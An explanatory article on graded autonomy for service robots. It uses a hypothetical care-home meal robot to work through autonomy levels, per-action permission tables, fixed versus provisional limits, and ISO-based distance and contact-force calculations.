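# Graded autonomy for service robots: limits that protect people, equipment and the robot, and how they widen with proven reliability

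## What a service robot is and what its autonomy consists of

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation. Service robots mop supermarket floors, carry linen through hospitals and bring plates to restaurant tables, and most of the people around them have no training in how to behave near a robot. Graded autonomy is a way to make it acceptable for robots to work among them. Before the robot starts work, someone decides which actions it may take alone, which need a person to approve or watch them, and which it may never take. These limits then change when the robot's record justifies it.

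The 2021 edition of ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, defines a service robot as one in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment" (ISO, 2021). The 2012 edition explicitly excluded industrial automation, whereas the 2021 edition relies on a separate definition of the industrial robot. A draft revision keeps the wording and gives examples: serving items, physical support, grooming and cleaning in personal use, and inspection, surveillance and food handling in professional use (ISO, 2025). Medical robots are a separate class, so a surgical robot is not a service robot.

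The same draft defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes, either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, for automation in an industrial environment. The classification depends on intended use, so the same arm on the same wheels can be an industrial robot in a car plant and a service robot in a hotel.

How people stay safe depends on the robot's use. The classic industrial arm is bolted to the floor inside a fence. ISO calls all the space its moving parts could sweep the "maximum space", and the portion that limiting devices leave open to it the "restricted space". For a bolted arm, the maximum space is a few metres across, so a fence and a gate switch that stops the arm when someone enters provide most of the protection. For a mobile robot, the maximum space is everywhere it could drive, and its limits are markers on floors and walls or lines in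 its software map. Fencing people out is not an option in a corridor where they live, so the safety standards differ. According to *service robots*, the definitions page of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and ISO 13482 covers service robots.

### A robot that brings lunch

The robot described here is hypothetical. It works in a care home, weighs 60 kg, has one arm, and moves on wheels at up to 1 m/s, which is a slow walk for a healthy adult but faster than many of the residents move. At each meal it collects covered trays from the kitchen, carries them along the corridors and into the residents' rooms, and sets each one on a table. Later it returns to collect the empty trays.

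The robot's surroundings are harder to handle than its task. Wheelchairs are parked along the handrails, and the floor is sometimes wet from mopping. Residents lean on walking frames. Some hear badly, and some have dementia and may step towards the robot or take hold of its arm. The bedrooms contain trailing cables, oxygen tubing and photographs in glass frames. The staff who could watch the robot are busiest at mealtimes, which is when it works.

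A robot like this can harm people, its equipment and surroundings, or itself. It could clip a walking frame as a resident turns, so that she falls and breaks a hip. It could catch a wheel on the stand of a feeding pump and pull it over. Or it could back over the top step of a staircase and wreck itself. Its limits have to cover all three of these safety dimensions, which overlap. For example, a 60 kg robot falling down a staircase is also a danger to anyone on the stairs.

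Safety engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard. The meal robot's hazards include its moving base, the hot soup and the elbow joint that can pinch a finger. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Knocking a resident down once in several years is a larger risk than brushing a chair leg twice a day, because the fall can be fatal. A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of harm, such as the protective stop that halts the wheels when a scanner detects a leg.

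The operating domain is the set of places, conditions, users and tasks for which somebody has shown that the robot works safely. The meal robot's domain might be carrying closed trays along dry ground-floor corridors during the day. A wet floor would then be outside the domain, even though the robot can still drive on it.

### Autonomy as a division of work

ISO defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform its intended tasks without human intervention, based on its current state and sensor data. ISO requires a robot to have some autonomy and classes a remote-controlled manipulator with none as a "robotic device". The IFR is less strict and includes some fully teleoperated systems, which a person steers from a distance throughout, in its service-robot statistics.

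The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles that carry arms and sensors. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table below paraphrases the levels and applies each to one action of the meal robot, putting down a lunch tray in a resident's room where several surfaces might be suitable.

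| Level | Who does what | The lunch tray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides everything and hands over only the execution | A carer picks the exact spot; the robot puts the tray there |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | The robot displays the free surfaces; the carer picks one |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the human may ignore | The display marks the overbed table as the best choice |
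| 4 | The computer selects one action; the human decides whether to carry it out | The robot proposes only the overbed table; the carer takes it up or drops it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The robot holds the tray until the carer presses "yes" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it | The robot announces the overbed table, waits ten seconds, then acts |
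| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports it | The robot sets the tray down and sends the carer a message |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request | The carer finds out by asking |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | The carer hears about it if the software rates it worth a message |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | The robot may judge that the resident should not have lunch now |

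The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the largest in practice, although it looks small in the table. At level 5 the robot waits for approval, so lunch goes cold if the carer is busy elsewhere. At level 6 silence counts as consent, and the robot sets the tray down on a table that nobody has checked. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human is told afterwards. The resident in the room will not notice that difference, but anyone who later wants to judge the robot by its record will.

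Some critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on which one to choose. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers that the levels in the 1978 report were never intended to do so. A more important limitation for robots is that the list mostly covers who decides, while a robot in a bedroom also has to perceive the room and move through it.

Beer, Fisk and Rogers built a scale of autonomy for service robots. They split a task into sensing, planning and acting, each of which can be done by the human, the robot or both. The scale has ten levels, from fully manual work to full autonomy, and delivering a lunch tray can illustrate several of them. In teleoperation, a carer steers the robot's arm with a joystick. In assisted teleoperation, she still steers, but the robot stops the arm before it hits the bedside lamp. Two higher levels are forms of shared control, which differ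 in who can intervene. In one, the robot does the job while the carer monitors it and redirects it if it has trouble. In the other, the robot works by itself and asks her for help if it finds no free surface for the tray. Under executive control, the carer gives only the goal, such as taking lunch to room 12, and the robot does the rest.

Existing robots can do much the same errand at several levels of autonomy, with the user doing less at each higher level. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a kitchen robot that fetches food and drink for people who command it by eye movements and brain signals. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot, picks the object and issues each action. At the middle level, the user picks a landmark and the robot drives there unaided. At the highest level, the user indicates only which food or drink they want.

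Both ten-level scales measure autonomy along a single dimension, and Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) argue in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that one dimension is not enough. Of the 500 research papers they reviewed, 238 used "autonomous" only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 papers used what the reviewers call operational autonomy, which is how little the human operator intervenes while the robot runs. Vague definitions can make findings appear to conflict. One study reported that more autonomy made people trust a robot more, and another reported that it made them trust it less. Kim and colleagues think both can be right, since the first seems to have measured how little humans intervened and the second how clever the robot was.

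They also object to treating human involvement and robot autonomy as shares of a fixed total, in which 90% human involvement must leave 10% for the robot. Both the carer and the meal robot are heavily involved when the carer walks beside it with a hand on the stop button while the robot steers, plans and places the tray by itself.

For writing rules, it is useful to define autonomy by the human's role, because a care home can prescribe that role. An autonomy level is then how much a human takes part in an action: doing it, approving it, watching it, or none of these. Roughly, levels 1 to 4 of the 1978 list correspond to doing, 5 to approving, 6 to watching, and the rest to none. The same robot can have different levels for different actions. The meal robot might drive down an empty corridor with nobody watching and, two minutes later, need a carer's approval to put soup within reach of a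 resident who tends to grab. Ordinary conversation, such as a resident thanking the robot, does not affect its autonomy, but a carer lowers it by pulling the robot back from the bed.

### Rules of engagement

"Rules of engagement" is a military term. *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a manual for military lawyers, gives the official US definition: directives from a competent military authority that set out the circumstances and limitations under which forces start or continue combat with other forces. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) applied the idea to machines in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. They noted that somebody will have to program a robot with the specific rules for each mission, and saw no special ethical problem in that as long as the rules stay within the laws of war.

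Much of this also applies in a care home. Someone with the authority to set the rules does so beforehand, and each rule sets conditions for an action. The rules are subordinate to the law, so a manager cannot use one to permit what a safety regulation forbids.

The military definition does not cover what to do when the conditions are not met. A service robot needs this just as much as the conditions themselves, so its rules of engagement also specify when it must ask, stop or withdraw. For example, a rule might allow the meal robot to enter a bedroom if the door is open and the resident is sitting or lying down. If the robot could not locate the resident, it would wait at the threshold and call a carer. If the resident told it to go away, it would leave.

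Military rules determine when to use force, but the meal robot has no occasion to use any, and one purpose of its rules is to prevent or soften contact with residents. The standing US rules are also classified, whereas a care home has good reason to post its robot's rules in the staff room, because carers and residents can only work around a machine whose behaviour they can predict.

### What the robot can do and what it may do

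ISO defines autonomy as an ability, which is different from permission, but the phrase "a fully autonomous robot" does not distinguish the two. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends against describing such a system with a single label. It proposes reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan and execute; what the software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable. An organisation assigns these last roles, so no test of the robot's arm could establish them.

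The meal robot's arm can open a bedside drawer and lift out a bottle of pills, but the robot is not permitted to do this, and better grippers will not change that. A manager might also permit the robot to use the lift even though it does not reliably detect the gap at the lift door. Forbidding something the robot can do safely is only inconvenient, while permitting something it cannot do safely can get people hurt. The autonomy envelope is the full set of actions a robot may take, together with the situations and levels in which it may take them. It should therefore lie inside what the robot has shown it can do safely.

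Permission can also be much more specific than ability. Each permission covers one identified robot doing one class of task at one site, at a stated autonomy level. For example, of two meal robots with identical hardware and software, one may enter bedrooms alone after a year of deliveries in the building without incident, while a carer accompanies the other because it has only just arrived.

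## How an autonomy envelope is defined

A manager can tell the staff that the robot should be careful near residents, but a computer cannot check a proposed movement against that sentence. It needs a rule that gives a definite answer for a definite case. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, devised a suitable form for robots that work partly alone and partly with human help. They call it the autonomy profile and write it as a function:

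κ : S × A → P(L)

S is the set of situations (called "states" in the paper) that the robot can tell apart, such as an empty corridor with a dry floor. A is the set of actions, such as driving forward or putting down a tray, and S × A is the set of all pairs of one situation and one action. L is the set of autonomy levels, and its power set P(L) contains every possible selection of levels, including all of them and none. The function κ (kappa) takes a situation s and an action a and returns the levels at which the robot may take that action there. The robot may act at level l only if l ∈ κ(s, a), meaning that l is one of the returned levels. Its planning software may choose only plans in which every step meets this condition.

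Basich and colleagues number the four human roles from 0 to 3. At level 0 a human does the action, at level 1 a human approves it beforehand, at level 2 a human watches and can take over, and at level 3 no human takes part. An action is forbidden if its set of allowed levels is empty, but a carer can still steer the robot through it if the set is {0}.

κ lists every permitted level because the highest one alone would not show which lower levels are ruled out. In one of their examples, a self-driving car must cross into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Before the car crosses, κ is {0, 1}, so a human either drives or gives approval. Once it is in the oncoming lane, κ is {0, 2}. The car can no longer safely stop and wait for an answer, so a human has to be watching already. The meal robot likewise cannot safely stop and wait halfway through a lift door.

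The function can only be as precise as the situations in S allow. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, reject labels such as "indoor operation" as too broad. They want the boundary to specify the robot's configuration, tools, payload and workspace, how close people are, what contact the robot may make, and who supervises it. The number of cases grows quickly with this much detail. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the floor is wet, distinguish 1,024 situations, and with twelve actions κ has 12,288 entries.

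Whoever defines an envelope writes rules that each cover many of these entries, rather than filling them in one at a time. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses rules of the form "if φ then δ", where φ (phi) is a condition that software can evaluate and δ (delta) is one of four verdicts: allow, modify, deny, or escalate to a human. κ has no "modify" verdict. With it, if the meal robot requests 1 m/s past an open bedroom door, the software can reduce the speed to 0.4 m/s without making the robot plan its route again. To get the same result from κ, the person defining the envelope would have to list fast and slow driving as two different actions.

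### One permitted set for each safety dimension

Each of the three safety dimensions yields its own function. A falls specialist could write the one for people, the building manager the one for equipment and surroundings, and the manufacturer the one for the robot. The envelope keeps only the levels that appear in all three sets, which is their intersection (∩):

κ(s, a) = κ_people(s, a) ∩ κ_surroundings(s, a) ∩ κ_robot(s, a)

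Suppose the robot is about to squeeze past a feeding pump in an otherwise empty corridor. The people and robot sets allow every level, but the surroundings set is {0, 1, 2} because the pump is expensive and tips easily. The intersection is therefore {0, 1, 2}, the same as the strictest set. When the sets have gaps, the intersection can be stricter than any one of them, as when {0, 1} and {0, 2} leave only {0}. It can also be empty for every useful action, and the robot then needs separate rules for conflicts.

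An average could hide a serious weakness in one dimension. *ARC*, a draft scheme for authorising robots (Eide and Holt, 2026), gives an invented example of a care-home meal robot assessed in eight areas of ability. The robot's weighted mean is 857, but it gets only a conditional result because it scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar tasks and surroundings, below the example's minimum of 750. Yang and colleagues similarly cap a robot's trustworthiness level at its least well supported safety-critical dimension, so strength in another dimension cannot make up for that weakness. Their dimensions differ from the three used here and include evidence and governance.

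Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a similar envelope for software agents in offices. An action is inside it only if it passes four tests, which concern the meaning of the task, the evidence used, the method and the authority to act. Armesto and Kolb prove that making any of these tests stricter can shrink the envelope but never enlarge it, provided the list of available actions stays the same. A manager can therefore add a restriction without accidentally permitting something new. The restriction can still cause trouble, because a robot that is forbidden to reverse in corridors, for example, may have no way to back out of a resident's path.

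### Fixed and provisional limits

Some limits in κ are hard constraints, which Basich and colleagues describe as technical, legal or ethical. Others are temporary and deliberately cautious, and people expect to revise them as the robot improves. A year of deliveries without incident is a good reason to stop watching the robot in a corridor, but not to let it into the medicine room, because that ban was never based on doubts about its driving. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes control software for robots that adapt during deployment, states that a proposal from a learning component cannot relax an authoritative constraint and that physical success cannot remove a prohibition.

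Eide and Holt's scheme has fixed limits of this kind. A robot that physically assists people can never progress beyond work that a human supervises live, however good its record. The cap is lower for clinical actions, where the robot is at most an instrument used by authorised healthcare staff.

Fixed limits can change if Parliament changes the law or an engineer fits a better gripper, but not because of the robot's delivery record. The simplest way to enforce this in software is to store the fixed and provisional limits separately and allow only actions that both permit. The manager or learning program that revises the provisional limits then has no access to the fixed ones. A mistaken revision can still remove a sensible precaution, but it cannot give the robot access to the medicine room.

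The provisional limits also need starting values. Basich and colleagues note that permitting exactly one level for every situation and action makes planning easy but may permanently rule out the best way of working, while imposing no limits lets the robot act at unsafe levels. They recommend stricter limits where failure would be more serious. Their simulated campus delivery robot started with levels {0, 1} at every door and road crossing, and could use level 3 where there was no obstacle.

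### What the robot can, may and must do

The autonomy profile covers only what a robot may do. Jeffrey Bradshaw, who studies teamwork between people and machines, and his colleagues distinguish this from what an agent can do and what it must do. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists the idea that autonomy is a single dimension, which Kim and colleagues also reject, as a common error, because self-sufficiency and self-directedness are different. Roughly, a self-sufficient robot can manage without help, and a self-directed one may decide for itself.

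"Must" adds obligations. In an example from Eide and Holt, a care-home resident tells the robot, "Give me my insulin." Besides leaving the insulin alone, the robot has to decline without distressing the resident, alert the nursing staff and record the exchange. A robot that ignored the resident would stay within κ but fail to meet these obligations.

The rules are consistent only if the robot is allowed to do everything it is required to do. Suppose the meal robot must return to its charger when its battery is low, but may pass a resident only if a carer is watching. These rules conflict when the battery is low, a resident is in the way and no carer is free to watch. Whoever writes the rules can search the table for such cases before the robot makes its first delivery.

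### Eight rules for the meal robot

The care home might write the illustrative rules below. A real home would need to justify each entry. "All" means {0, 1, 2, 3} and "none" means the empty set.

| Situation and action | People | Equipment and surroundings | Robot | Permitted levels | Dimension that sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, dry corridor: drive along it | all | all | all | all | None of the three |
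| Resident within reach: drive past | {0, 2} | all | all | {0, 2} | People (provisional) |
| Resident seated at a table: set down hot soup | {0, 1} | all | all | {0, 1} | People (provisional) |
| Empty lift with open doors: drive in | all | all | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | Robot (provisional) |
| Halfway across the lift sill: keep going | all | {0, 2, 3} | {0, 1, 2} | {0, 2} | Surroundings and robot (provisional) |
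| Locked medicine room: enter | none | {0} | all | none | People (fixed) |
| Battery below 15%: start another delivery | all | all | none | none | Robot (fixed) |
| Battery below 15%, empty corridor: return to the charger | all | all | all | all | None; the robot must do this |

The robot can drive past a resident only while a carer is watching, because approval given ten seconds earlier doesn't help if the resident turns around. Serving soup instead requires a carer's approval beforehand. The carer has to judge whether the resident is alert enough that day before the robot brings the bowl, because someone watching may see the resident reach for it too late to step in.

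The robot cannot use level 1 on the lift sill because it would be between closing doors while it waited for an answer. It cannot use level 3 either, because a wheel might drop into the gap. The carer who approved the entry therefore has to stay until the robot is inside.

The rule about passing residents is probably the most burdensome, because someone is within the robot's reach for much of every mealtime. The robot can avoid some of this burden by stopping until the resident has gone by, if the home permits that at level 3. A manager would still want to review this rule before the others.

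### Why one level for the whole robot misleads

A single rating such as "level 2" does not fit this robot, because the autonomy it should have depends on the task and the place. Level 2 would give it too much autonomy in the medicine room and too little in the empty corridor. It would also be wrong for serving soup, which needs approval beforehand. Applying the lowest level in the table to everything would keep the robot in its charging bay, and applying the highest would let it serve soup unsupervised.

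A robot can use several levels of autonomy in a single errand. On the first run of one task, Basich and colleagues' simulated delivery robot left 12.5% of its actions to a human, asked for approval for 45.8% and took 41.7% alone. For this reason, Eide and Holt assign levels to grants instead of robots, and Yang and colleagues let one robot have different levels for different tasks, tools and places.

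Bradshaw and colleagues go further and list clearly separated "levels of autonomy" among their myths. The criticism also applies to κ. "Watching" could mean a carer walking beside the robot or someone in an office with six video feeds. Both would count as level 2, though only the carer could catch a falling tray. The home can reduce the problem by defining each level by criteria that somebody can check, such as the carer's distance from the robot and the time needed to stop it.

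### Cases that nobody listed

A finite table cannot cover everything that might happen in a care home. Its author is unlikely to anticipate a visitor's dog asleep across a doorway, or a resident who decides to ride on the robot. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that robots inevitably encounter new situations and unanticipated combinations of tasks and constraints.

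The usual reply is to add a last row for everything else. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which expresses permissions and prohibitions for software agents as code, includes a setting that denies anything not explicitly permitted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) marks types of action as permitted, prohibited or unspecified, and does not permit unspecified actions that have real consequences. Armesto and Kolb's agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either refers the decision to a human or does nothing. For the meal robot, the last row could be {0, 1}, with an instruction to stop if nobody answers, although stopping is not always the safest choice.

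This default is necessary, but it works only if the robot recognises that the case is unlisted. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that judges road crossings only by the number of vehicles nearby, so it cannot tell a foggy crossing from a clear one. Its human supervisor may also consider visibility, weather and the time of day. In a similar example, the robot records only that a door is closed, and its supervisor may appear to approve half the requests at random. Once the robot also records the door's size, it may find that the supervisor approves every light door and refuses every heavy one.

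The meal robot could make a more dangerous version of this mistake. If it cannot detect water, it will match a freshly mopped corridor to the first row of the table and drive on at level 3, so the last row never applies. It is safer to require positive evidence, so that the first row applies only when a sensor confirms that the floor is dry.

Armesto and Kolb handle doubtful evidence by letting the agent act alone only if the probability that the action passes all their tests is at least α(R(a)). R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The meal robot might need 95% confidence to drive down a corridor and 99.9% to pass close to a resident. This rule helps when a sensor gives a blurred picture, but it does little about a feature that the robot does not represent at all, because the robot can then be very confident and wrong.

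Listed actions can also cause trouble in combination. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an employee may draft payments and approve payments, but may not approve a payment they drafted. The meal robot might have permission to put soup on an overbed table and to move the table closer to the resident. Doing so in that order could tip the soup into the resident's lap. To prevent this, the envelope's author can either add "the table is carrying something hot" to the situations in S or write a separate rule about sequences.

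This caution makes a robot less useful. Armesto and Kolb count needless referrals to a human as failures in their own right, and Qin and colleagues point out that unnecessary restriction can leave a robot frozen mid-task. Suppose the meal robot makes 120 deliveries a day and each question takes two minutes of a carer's time. If one delivery in ten raises a question, the carers lose 24 minutes a day. If half do, they lose two hours and might prefer to deliver the meals themselves.

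Armesto and Kolb propose measuring the share of referrals in which the human changed the outcome or confirmed that the case needed approval. If carers in the care home have answered "yes" to a question four hundred times in a row, that question is a good candidate for a new row in the table. Whether the robot may add that row itself, by learning from the answers, is a separate decision.

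## Limits that protect people

The care home's table requires a carer to watch whenever the meal robot drives past a resident, but it doesn't set a maximum speed or a minimum distance. Two physical methods can set these limits. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. In power and force limiting, the designer accepts that the robot will sometimes touch people and keeps the contact too gentle to injure them. Both methods come from factories. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for people who work beside industrial robots without a fence, describes them and is the source of the formulas and body values below.

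### Keeping enough distance to stop

A robot cannot stop at the instant its scanner detects someone. Its computer needs time to react, its wheels need time to brake, and the person may keep walking towards it all the while. The protective distance S is the smallest gap at which the robot can still reach a standstill before the two meet:

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the robot's reaction time and t_s is its stopping time. The first term is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, and the second is how far the robot rolls before it begins to brake. B is the braking distance. If the braking is constant, B = v_r·t_s/2, because the robot's average speed during the stop is half its starting speed. C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or foot can get past the edge of the monitored area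 before the sensor detects it. Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose the meal robot reacts in 0.1 s and needs 0.4 s to stop from 0.8 m/s and 0.15 s to stop from 0.3 m/s. The person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, and C and Z total 0.2 m.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.8 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
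| Robot rolls while reacting | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 m | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 m |
| Robot brakes | 0.8 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.16 m | 0.3 × 0.15 / 2 ≈ 0.02 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.24 m | about 0.65 m |

Slowing from 0.8 m/s to 0.3 m/s nearly halves the distance the robot must keep from the resident, mostly because she has less time to walk into its path. This accounts for 0.40 m of the 0.59 m saved. In a corridor 2 m wide, a robot 0.5 m wide that keeps to one wall leaves about 0.9 m between itself and a resident by the opposite wall whose walking frame is 0.6 m wide. It may therefore pass her at 0.3 m/s but not at 0.8 m/s.

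The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machinery. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the new safety standard for robots like this one, has a footnote telling designers to consider whether such figures suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". Most residents walk more slowly than 1.6 m/s, so the figure gives them extra margin. But it is too low for a visiting grandchild running down the corridor at 3 m/s, which would raise the distance at 0.8 m/s to 1.94 m.

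The allowance of 0.2 m is also optimistic unless the sensors cover the whole body. A scanner at shin height detects a resident's legs but misses her outstretched arm. ISO 13855 uses 0.85 m for an arm's reach. If that figure replaced the 0.2 m, the robot would need about 1.9 m of separation at 0.8 m/s and 1.3 m at 0.3 m/s, and it could no longer pass anyone in the corridor without stopping. The home would therefore benefit more from better sensors than from better brakes.

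The robot also cannot keep its distance from someone it has not yet detected. If a resident steps out of her bedroom 0.2 m in front of a robot moving at 0.8 m/s and stands still, the robot travels 0.08 m before it starts braking and is still moving at 0.4 m/s when it hits her. From 0.3 m/s, it stops within about 0.05 m, before reaching her. This is a good reason to slow the robot at open doors, even when the corridor looks empty, and to limit the force of a collision.

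### Limiting the force of a contact

A robot can hurt a person by bumping or trapping them, and ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for each kind of contact, by body region. In transient contact, the robot bumps a body part that is free to move away, and the force lasts a fraction of a second. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot traps the body part against something solid, such as a leg against a bed frame, and the force continues until the robot backs off. For most regions, the transient limit is twice the clamping limit.

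| Body region | Clamping limit | Transient limit | Stiffness | Effective mass of the body part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no value | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |

One newton (N) is roughly the weight of a 100 g apple. The face has no transient value because designers are supposed to prevent all blows to it.

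There are also limits on pressure, since the same force does more damage through a small area. If the corner of a tray presses on a resident's breastbone with 140 N over 1 cm², the force is just acceptable, but the pressure of 140 N/cm² exceeds the limit of 120 N/cm² for the breastbone. A designer can fix this by rounding the corner, without slowing the robot.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring. At the moment of contact, the energy of the two bodies' relative motion is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they meet. The spring absorbs this energy as it compresses, and when its force reaches F it has stored F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within F:

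v = F/√(μk)

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, the force needed per unit of compression. The effective mass μ combines the masses of the body part, m_H, and the robot, m_R, by the rule 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R. It is always smaller than either mass, because a light object is easily pushed aside and absorbs little of the energy.

Suppose the base of the meal robot bumps a resident's shin. The robot's whole mass moves together, so m_R is 60 kg. With m_H at 75 kg, μ is about 33.3 kg. The stiffness of 60 N/mm is 60,000 N/m, so √(μk) is about 1,414, and the transient limit of 260 N allows a speed of at most 260/1,414, or 0.18 m/s. Even the slow pass at 0.3 m/s would exceed the limit if the robot failed to stop. If the leg is against a bed frame, it cannot move away, so μ rises to the robot's full 60 kg. Keeping the force below the clamping limit of 130 N would then require a speed of 0.07 m/s.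 The motors must also stop pushing, since wheels with good grip could press a 60 kg robot forward with about 350 N.

At 0.18 m/s, the robot takes almost three minutes to travel a 30 m corridor, which would delay lunch for people at the far end. A better solution is a soft bumper. Foam with a stiffness of 10 N/mm raises the permitted speed to 0.49 m/s, because the foam and the shin act as two springs in series with a combined stiffness of about 8.6 N/mm. The foam has to compress by 26 mm, so a thin rubber strip would not be enough.

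The arm is much lighter. ISO counts half of its moving mass plus whatever it is carrying, so an arm with 6 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg plate has an m_R of 4 kg. The same formula would allow it to hit a resident's chest at 0.93 m/s. But a seated resident's face is at about the height of the arm, and no transient contact with the face is acceptable, so the arm has to be kept at a distance from seated residents.

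The safety of a robot depends on how it is used, so one sold as a "collaborative robot" can still be dangerous. Even a gentle arm is dangerous if it holds a fork at eye level. A member of the ISO committee for industrial robots writes in ELE Times that the committee avoids the word "cobot" because only an application can be collaborative.

The meal robot needs both a speed limit based on its distance from people and a bumper. The speed limit protects people while the sensors work and the robot has room to stop, and the bumper limits the harm when someone appears too close. Software can recalculate the speed limit many times a second as people move.

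### Whom the contact limits may not fit

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small metal probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. ISO used the 75th percentile of the values for each point as the limit. Taken literally, this means three-quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below the limit. The force limits draw on earlier studies of contact injuries.

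These choices make sense in a factory, where the people near the robot are adults fit enough to work. Pain also usually starts well before injury, which leaves a safety margin. In a care home that margin may be gone. A resident who takes blood thinners may bruise badly from a bump that a volunteer would barely notice, and one with brittle bones may suffer a fracture. A person with advanced dementia may be in pain and unable to tell anyone. A small child has a lighter body and softer bones, and her face may be level with the edge of the tray.

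No simple correction factor covers all of these people. However, the permitted speed is proportional to the force, so any reduction in the force limit lowers the speed by the same percentage. If the home halves the force limit for the lower leg, the robot without its bumper can move at no more than 0.09 m/s.

A more serious problem is that the limits concern pain at the point of contact, while the worst outcome in a care home is usually a fall. If a 60 kg resident stood rigidly with her weight 10 cm in from the edge of her feet, a steady push of about 65 N at hip height would tip her over. The clamping limit for the pelvis in ISO/TS 15066 is 180 N, nearly three times as much. A healthy adult would take a step and recover, but many residents cannot. A home that used the contact limits alone could therefore permit a painless push that makes a resident fall and break a hip.

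So the table's rule for passing residents should rely mainly on distance, with contact limits as a backup. The robot's weight also matters, because a 60 kg machine that topples onto someone can far exceed any of these limits and injure them.

### Harm without a collision

A robot can also hurt a resident without touching her. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) found that engineers had well-established ways to look for hazards in hardware and software but had paid little attention to hazards from people and surroundings. People close doors, move furniture, leave toolboxes on the floor and skip safety procedures once a task becomes routine.

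Their own method starts from the robot's tasks. The analyst breaks each task into steps and asks what could go wrong at each one, using a set of prompts adapted from software engineering. Typical prompts are that the step does not happen, happens too early or too late, or happens with the wrong content. Applied to "give the tray to the resident in room 12", they turn up several hazards that have nothing to do with speed:

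- If the tray never arrives, a diabetic resident who has already had her insulin may become dangerously ill.
- If it arrives too early, the soup may still be hot enough to scald.
- If it is the wrong tray, it may contain nuts, or food that she cannot swallow safely.

Woodman and colleagues then sort hazards by severity and frequency into four classes, from intolerable to negligible, and write a safety requirement for each hazard in the worst two. They concede that the ratings depend on judgement and experience, and that frequency is harder to judge in more complex surroundings. In a care home, the staff who know the residents can probably make these judgements better than the manufacturer.

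A measure against one hazard can worsen another. For example, an emergency stop that saves a resident from a bump could spill hot soup on her. The braking in the worked example, a deceleration of 2 m/s², tilts the surface of a liquid by about 11 degrees. In a bowl 18 cm across, the soup rises almost 2 cm at the front edge, and an abrupt stop makes it slosh higher still. Braking half as hard would spill less, but it would lengthen the protective distance at 0.8 m/s from 1.24 m to 2.04 m. Lids that lock during the journey avoid this trade-off. Serving still carries a risk, because liquid at 60 °C can burn skin deeply within seconds and a frail resident may not pull her hand away in time. To reduce that risk, the kitchen can set a maximum temperature, and the tray can carry a sensor that keeps the lid locked until the soup has cooled.

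A robot that stops whenever someone comes near can trip people, because it becomes a low obstacle in a corridor where people are looking at their feet or at the far door. It may also block a handrail that a resident was about to hold. The stopping rule should therefore cover where the robot may stand, and lights or sounds should make it noticeable to people with poor sight or hearing.

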